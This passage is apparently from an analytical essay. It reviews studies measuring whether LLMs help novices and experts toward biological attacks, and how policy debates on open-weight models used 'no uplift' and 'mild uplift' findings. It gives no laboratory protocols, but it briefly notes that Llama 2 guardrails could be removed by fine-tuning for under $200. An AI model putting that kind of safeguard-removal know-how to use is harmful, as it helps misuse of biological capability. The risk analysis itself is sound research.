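Active Site's own announcement is the clearest about uncertainty. The organisation wrote that its "confidence intervals are wide", that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result, and that measuring the effect precisely would take a larger sample. It called the better results on individual tasks "directional signs". It reported that the LLM arm did better at 16 of 17 steps, apparently counting only the core tasks.

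But immediately after the two success rates, Active Site gives a best estimate for uplift of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. Readers would naturally take this as the interval for those two rates, but that interval is 0.24 to 2.62. The narrower range matches the post-hoc model's interval for the core tasks. The upper ends are similar, so the mistake hardly affects how worried anyone should be, but it makes the nine successes look like stronger evidence than they are by themselves.

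Righetti's post for METR is mainly about the lessons of running such a trial, and refers readers elsewhere for the results. It describes "signs of helpfulness at individual steps" and no significant effect on the core tasks together, but gives no interval in the text. Righetti also writes that the trial suggests the current risk from AI in biology is lower than most experts had thought. This draws a conclusion about risk from a result about laboratory skills, much as RAND's summaries drew one from a result about plans. Righetti is more careful, though, and warns that the trial covers only one kind of threat and that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world.

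Outside accounts were more uneven. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, describes the improvement as "statistically uncertain but directionally consistent", which is a good short summary. But it applies the 1.4-fold figure to people's progress through the steps, when it describes success at a typical task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, mentions both the lack of a significant improvement and the "modest gains in intermediate progress", without indicating how uncertain those gains are.

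The least informative headline is Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. The figure is correct, but 55% of novices succeeded without an LLM, so most of that success cannot be attributed to AI. The article itself reports that the trial found no significant overall improvement.

A fair summary could have been almost as short as these: "Novices rarely completed the core laboratory work with 2025 chatbots (4 of 77) or without them (5 of 76), so the trial could not rule out that chatbots doubled the completion rate."

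### What forecasters expected

A null result can change people's minds if they expected something else. While the trial was under way, its organisers asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the predictions of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. None of them knew the results.

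| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was strong evidence against these predictions, even though it was weak evidence about whether LLMs help. If the true success rate with LLMs had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been less than one in 200.

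Parry and colleagues summarize the surprise as "LLMs were less useful than expected". Whether the data show this depends on whether usefulness is measured as a difference or a ratio. The forecasters' overall medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which is far outside the trial's interval, but also a ratio of 2.25 (27 divided by 12), which is inside it. Much of the forecasters' error was in underestimating how hard the work would be for a novice with any tools. This is clearest for the virologists, who know the work best and overestimated the control arm's success rate more than fourfold.

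The forecasters had also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage in 2028. Three months later, after learning the trial's result, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a reasonable response to a trial of one part of the problem, but the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, so the trial wasn't the only influence on their answers.

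Advance forecasts are a useful addition to preregistration. Preregistration fixes what the researchers will count as the main result, and forecasts record what other people expected before they could claim to have known it all along. The forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk under hypothetical results. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a later trial found a success rate of 25% with LLMs and 5% without. If a trial does find this, the estimate will make it harder to dismiss the finding as unimportant or to exaggerate it.

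### A large effect at a computer and a tiny pilot

Zhang and colleagues published their trial of computer-based biology problems in the same month and concluded that novices with LLMs were "4.16× more accurate" than those without. Others, including the review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, repeated the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with LLMs were about 3.4 times as accurate. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when success is rare, but the gap grows as success becomes more common.

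The effect is large and clearly significant on either measure, and people with LLMs did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. For the eighth set, the researchers gave participants a published paper describing the method they needed, and the two groups scored about the same. LLMs may therefore help a lot when people have to find the right information but much less when they already have it.

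This trial also had few participants relative to its number of results. Ten people without a science background did most of the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47 people with technical training typically did one coding task each. Comparing people with themselves is efficient because it removes differences in ability between groups, but ten people are a narrow basis for a claim about novices in general, however many questions they answer.

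The ranges from the two trials just overlap, although it would be easy to summarize one as a fourfold effect and the other as no effect. The laboratory trial's pooled interval reaches 2.62, and the lower end of the interval that Zhang and colleagues report is about 2.4 when converted from odds to accuracy. The effect at a computer was probably larger, but the data do not show that LLMs were useless in the laboratory.

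A null result can come with a large ratio. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common three-day procedure, five with a ChatGPT model and five with only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Someone could call this a threefold uplift, but if ChatGPT had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. With five people per group, one group would need at least four more successes than the other for a significant result.

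The paper says the study was too small for statistical conclusions. It describes the results as "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", which is true, but they are just as consistent with no uplift. The paper also miscounts the successes after two attempts. It reports that three of the five people in the control arm eventually succeeded, but by its own account one succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. With only five people in the arm, one miscounted person changes that arm's success rate by 20 percentage points.

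### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

Many people attributed the trial's result to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge. Participants' opinions fit this explanation, since both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Participants with LLMs also became less confident that the models were helping, while those without them became more confident that LLMs would have helped.

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published a reanalysis that supports a different explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) looked at a part of the cloning task that people do at a computer, choosing the right materials and method before they start. The original trial counted 56 people in the LLM arm as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made the laboratory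 work look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them correct. According to participants' notebooks, only 29 made their final attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so the laboratory work may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed, and bad advice from the models more of one. The 29 may also have been more capable than the others, since people who spot a model's mistakes might be better at laboratory work too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the rest would have succeeded with the right materials. The recount also makes the result of 21 of 22 steps less certain, because choosing the right materials was one of them.

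If novices failed mainly for lack of practice, better models might not help them much, but if they failed because the models were wrong, later models could help a good deal more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. Only another trial can show what novices would do with the better answers. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change, with a median prediction that 7% of people with LLMs would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial.

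## What each wording implied for policy

In 2024 American officials were deciding whether to restrict powerful AI models, especially those with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. People in that debate used "no uplift" to argue against special limits on models, and "mild uplift" to argue for more testing and for safeguards. Both arguments also depend on premises that neither study tested.

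### From "no uplift" to no restrictions

The argument from "no uplift" is that an LLM adds little risk because the internet already provides the information an attacker would need, so special limits on LLMs, especially on open weights, are unjustified.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the most careful version in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued for measuring marginal risk, the extra risk that open models create compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Under their framework, anyone who warns of a misuse should describe the threat, the risk and defences that exist without open models, the evidence of marginal risk, how easily society could defend itself, and the assumptions behind the analysis. They applied the framework to seven earlier studies of various misuses and found six incomplete, including one on biosecurity.

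Uplift is part of marginal risk, so the RAND and OpenAI studies were obvious evidence. Kapoor and colleagues cite both in a footnote as finding that LLMs do not "significantly increase" access to the information needed for an attack. But RAND scored plans, not access to information, and OpenAI's estimates were positive. "Significantly" is also ambiguous, because a statistician will think of p-values and an official will think of the size of the effect.

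The paper's main conclusion is that current research is insufficient to characterise the marginal risk. This is more cautious than the footnote, and it is different from finding that the risk is low. But Kapoor and colleagues advise policymakers to consider further interventions once the uncertainty has fallen, if the marginal risk then proves large enough. Under that rule, neither an inconclusive study nor a reassuring one leads to a restriction. They acknowledge that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of release against the risk.

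The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the same concept in its July 2024 report on open weights. In the chapter *Public Safety*, the agency wrote that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with the internet. The tasks included work on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which neither RAND nor OpenAI had tested. The footnote to NTIA's statement cites no uplift study, but gives Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold as a "counterpoint".

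Shortly before this, NTIA had written that it "remains unclear" how much weapons-related information open models provide beyond closed models and search engines, and there it did cite RAND. This wording describes the evidence better, and it was enough to support the advice in NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, which was that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time", should monitor them actively, and should keep the option of restricting some of them later.

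Both studies support the premise that the information is already online, but this doesn't show that an LLM adds little, because people can fail to find, understand or combine freely available information. Experts in OpenAI's study scored higher with GPT-4 than with the internet alone, as did novices with LLMs in the later trial by Zhang and colleagues.

Extending these results to open-weight models has the least support, because people who download a model can train away its guardrails. NTIA cites an estimate that removing them from one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200. RAND tested no model without guardrails, and in OpenAI's study only the experts had access to a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests. One point in favour of open weights is that GPT-4 was probably more capable than any model people could download at the time.

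Two features of open weights also make a mistake harder to correct. First, developers cannot recall weights once they have published them, while a government that restricts a model can later lift the restriction. Second, each release can raise the baseline against which the next one is judged. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) repeats the sensible point that a model adds little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But if ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the previous one, each looks harmless compared with its predecessor, even though together they multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

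### From "mild uplift" to testing and safeguards

The argument from "mild uplift" is that GPT-4 already helps a little and later models will help more, so companies should keep testing and prepare safeguards. OpenAI reasoned this way, writing that future systems could possibly "provide sizable benefits to malicious actors" and calling for a large set of evaluations and effective ways to reduce the risk.

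The study provided moderate evidence that GPT-4 helps experts with written answers. It tested only one model, so it couldn't provide evidence of a trend. The claim about later models was therefore a forecast, though a reasonable one given how fast LLMs were improving. The study also didn't test whether the benefits of safeguards outweigh their drawbacks. That assumption is easy to accept for more testing, which is less burdensome than withholding a model, but harder to accept for strict limits.

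The case for more testing hardly depends on finding uplift, because anyone who considers a small study with no significant difference inconclusive has the same reason to run another. Mouton and colleagues called it "prudent to monitor future developments", wanted regular exercises with more researchers and more models, and said that proactive measures would become necessary if LLMs got better at planning. OpenAI wanted work on safeguards to start sooner, but otherwise the two organisations gave much the same advice despite labelling their results differently. Neither asked for restrictions on existing models.

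Even officials who relied on "no uplift" recommended some precaution. In *Risks of AIxBio*, a January 2024 white paper, staff of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) wrote that LLMs "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon, and cited RAND. They also urged developers to think about guardrails before LLMs became more sophisticated. A table in the paper lists the risk from an expert with an LLM as "None of concern currently", which fits poorly with OpenAI's study, where experts were the group that gained more.

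"Mild uplift" could also be used to argue against regulation. In April 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*. The article cites RAND's statement that LLMs "do not increase the risk" and OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift" as proof that experts had changed their minds. It concludes that a ban on open-source LLMs would have been "a severe overreaction".

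A ban might well have been an overreaction, but the two studies are weak evidence of an about-face. In one of the warnings ITIF quotes, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, told Congress what AI might do "in the next few years", which tests of models from 2023 could not refute.

### When a null result should change a decision

How much a null result should matter depends on what officials would have done without it. The following example shows this with invented numbers.

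Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and the damage would be $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year. Officials believe there is a 30% chance that a new model doubles the risk and a 70% chance that it makes no difference. A restriction on the model would prevent half of any increase. If the model doubles the risk, the restriction saves $500 million a year in expected damage. Since the officials think there is a 30% chance of this, the restriction is worth $150 million a year to them.

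They now commission an uplift study, and it finds no significant difference. A harmless model would produce that result 95% of the time. The study is small, with a statistical power of 20%, so a dangerous model would produce it 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous is now

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27.

The study has lowered the officials' estimate from 30% to 27%, and the value of the restriction from $150 million to about $133 million. If the study had had 90% power, the same null result would have lowered the estimate to about 4% and the value to about $22 million. Whether either result matters depends on what the restriction costs:

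| Yearly cost of the restriction | Before the study | After a null result, 20% power | After a null result, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| $100 million | Restrict | Restrict | Do not restrict |
| $1 billion | Do not restrict | Do not restrict | Do not restrict |

The null result changes the decision only when the restriction has a middling cost and the study has enough statistical power (at least 45% for the $100 million restriction). A cheap safeguard, such as a filter on a company's own servers, is worth keeping even after a strong null result. A very expensive one isn't worthwhile whatever the study finds, because it would cost more than it saved even if the model were certainly dangerous.

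A null result also doesn't change the decision of officials who were not going to act. If they had initially put the chance of danger at 10%, the restriction would have been worth only $50 million to them, less than its $100 million cost. A significant result could have changed their decision, because even from the study with 20% power, it would have raised their estimate to 31% and the value of the restriction to $154 million.

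The calculation assumes that a model that doubles the risk of an attack would also do well in the study. There may be only a 50% chance of that if the study tests planning but the danger lies in laboratory work. In that case, after a null result from the study with 90% power, the restriction is still worth $96 million, just under its cost. A null result is weaker evidence when a study tests the wrong activity, just as it is when a study tests too few people.

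This makes it hard to apply the January 2024 studies to the example. RAND's study had about 50% power to detect a one-point gain in the average plan's score. Its null result could therefore have justified dropping the $100 million restriction only if a model that doubled the risk would improve plans by about a point. Nobody knows how gains on RAND's scale affect the risk of an attack.

### The reply to precaution

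Critics of precaution can object that the conclusion in this example depends mostly on the assumed $1 trillion in damage. If the damage were $100 trillion, the restriction would be worth about $2.2 billion a year even after the strong null result, and officials would impose every restriction in the table. Anyone who assumes a large enough disaster can justify any restriction, and no feasible study could change that conclusion. The same reasoning would justify restricting search engines and university libraries, which might also help an attacker.

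This is a good objection to precaution without numbers, but it does not show that a risk should be ignored until it is proven. Most people insure against fire without proof that one will happen. It would be fairer to ask anyone who proposes a restriction to state how likely and how large the harm is, what losses the restriction would cause, and what result would persuade them to lift it. OpenAI's remark that missed dangers may do more harm than false alarms needs the same figures, because a false alarm that stops a useful product also does considerable harm.

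Limits on AI can also slow useful biology research. Kapoor and colleagues point out that safety measures on closed models make some research difficult or impossible, and that scientists need lasting access to the same model to reproduce results. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic does not make such abilities generally available in its most capable model, because they could also help someone develop a weapon. If this restriction delays a treatment, the patients who would have received it are worse off.

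Some proposals try to reduce this cost. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report described in the same Axios article, suggested tiers of access so that legitimate scientists could still use the biological datasets most open to misuse. Tiered access would move a restriction in the example from the $100 million row towards the $10 million row, where it makes sense even if the risk is probably small.

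Other measures do not depend on whether LLMs help attackers at all. ITIF favours stronger biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the most effective interventions may come after an attacker has obtained information. RAND's 2026 report also includes measures to disrupt access to materials and detect signs of misuse. These measures work whether an attacker learns from a library or a chatbot, so governments need not wait for a better uplift study before adopting them. Such measures had apparently received less attention than the models. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, another RAND paper, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) wrote that researchers had done significant work on evaluating the risk, but that practical steps to reduce it remained underdeveloped.

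### How quickly the findings expired

RAND and OpenAI both tested models from the summer of 2023. When NTIA wrote about "current models" in July 2024, this evidence was about a year old. That same month Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, which neither study had covered.

Mouton and colleagues called the durability of their finding "an open question" because they did not know whether attack planning lay just beyond what LLMs could help with or would always be out of reach. NTIA also said that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models with open weights, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

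Later writers could easily misdate a finding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, reports the biotechnology commission's conclusion that AI models do not meaningfully increase bioweapon risks "as of late 2024", and cites RAND's work among its sources. But the commission published its white paper in January 2024, and the models RAND used were from summer 2023, more than a year before the date the survey gives.

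The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found that models had advanced substantially on tests of biological weapons expertise since May 2024, and that large-scale risks from near-future models were increasingly hard to rule out. In May 2025, ten months after NTIA's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The US government's tone also changed. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Trump administration warned that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors". Better models may not be the only reason for this change, since a new administration had taken office after NTIA's report.

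A null result goes out of date faster than a positive one. If a model helps attackers, its successors probably will too, unless their developers add safeguards, but a null result for one model is little evidence about the next. In the decision example, a strong null result lowered the officials' estimate of danger to 4%, but only for the model in the study. If a more capable model brings the estimate back to 30%, the $100 million restriction is worth its cost again. A policy that relies on a null result therefore needs to set a date for the next trial.

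Even a null result about one set of weights can go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm a model could eventually cause, because other people can train it further. Laboratory results may not stay current much longer than results about planning. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and by November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held back the trial's novices.

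### A false sense of security

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that flawed assessments may create "a false sense of security" and so make it more likely that someone will use a biological weapon. They object to weak benchmarks and, above all, to the belief that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop a novice whatever a chatbot tells them.

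They first argue that people can put more of this knowledge into words than experts assume. Their examples include a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and earlier efforts to write down the steps of difficult work with viruses. From these cases they list things that a technical project needs to succeed and that an LLM could describe. They then held conversations with three models from 2024, including Meta's Llama 3.1, and report that the models gave accurate guidance through a demanding virology task. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

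Some assessments had relied on the need for tacit knowledge. When OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, it rated their biological risk as limited, partly because making a threat takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace", as Peppin and colleagues quote it. The claim was plausible, but OpenAI had not published a laboratory trial that tested it, so a reader could easily have mistaken an assumption about novices for a result.

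The case that contemporary models increase the risk is weaker. Brent and McKelvey had no control arm, so their conversations cannot measure uplift, and neither could RAND's examples of October 2023. The Norwegian case shows that an amateur can sometimes succeed at difficult technical work, but he did so without an LLM, and the work was chemistry rather than biology.

Support for the point about tacit knowledge has since grown. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills.

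### The case that the danger lies in the future

A year before Brent and McKelvey, Peppin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the research on LLMs and on specialised biological models, and judged that popular fears went beyond the evidence. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that it would be irresponsible to read their findings as a dismissal of the risk.

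Their main argument is that information is an early link in the chain from an idea to an attack, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They mention estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They want researchers to study how AI affects the entire chain, with more attention to specialised biological models, and they advise policymakers not to mandate assessments that lack rigour.

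Difficult later steps make an attack unlikely, but they don't by themselves make an LLM's contribution small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the right information and a 1% chance of completing everything else, for a total of 0.5%. An LLM that raises the first figure to 75% raises the total to 0.75%, which is still low but 50% higher than before. If the attacker would have found the information 95% of the time anyway, even a perfect LLM could raise the total only from 0.95% to 1%. The argument about the whole chain is therefore strongest when lack of information is not what holds attackers back. OpenAI suspected this was the case but did not test it.

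Peppin and colleagues are also more reassured by the uplift studies than their own criticisms justify. They describe the research as immature and often speculative, yet conclude that publicly available LLMs do not "meaningfully increase" the risk of someone planning and carrying out an attack. They write in the caption of their table that all three comparisons with the internet found a non-significant increase. But RAND found a decrease, and the table itself lists the significance of Anthropic's Claude 3 result as unclear. The three comparisons were also not fully independent of one another, because the same consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all of them.

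The two papers disagree partly about where the burden of proof lies. Peppin and colleagues begin their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and treat the claim of danger as the extraordinary one. Brent and McKelvey worry more about unproven claims of safety. Better data could narrow this disagreement without ending it, since people who agree on how likely harm is may still disagree about how bad a mistake would be.

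Some experts have remained sceptical since the newer models were released. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a 2026 article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, says in its summary that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. Guerra, whose RAND report recommends nine new measures, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The sceptics' best evidence is the Active Site trial, whose results indicate that a very large effect on novices' laboratory work is unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025.

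It is now harder for sceptics to say, as Walsh did in March 2024, that nobody has reported any biological misuse involving AI. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that worried the company, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). However, these cases do not measure uplift.
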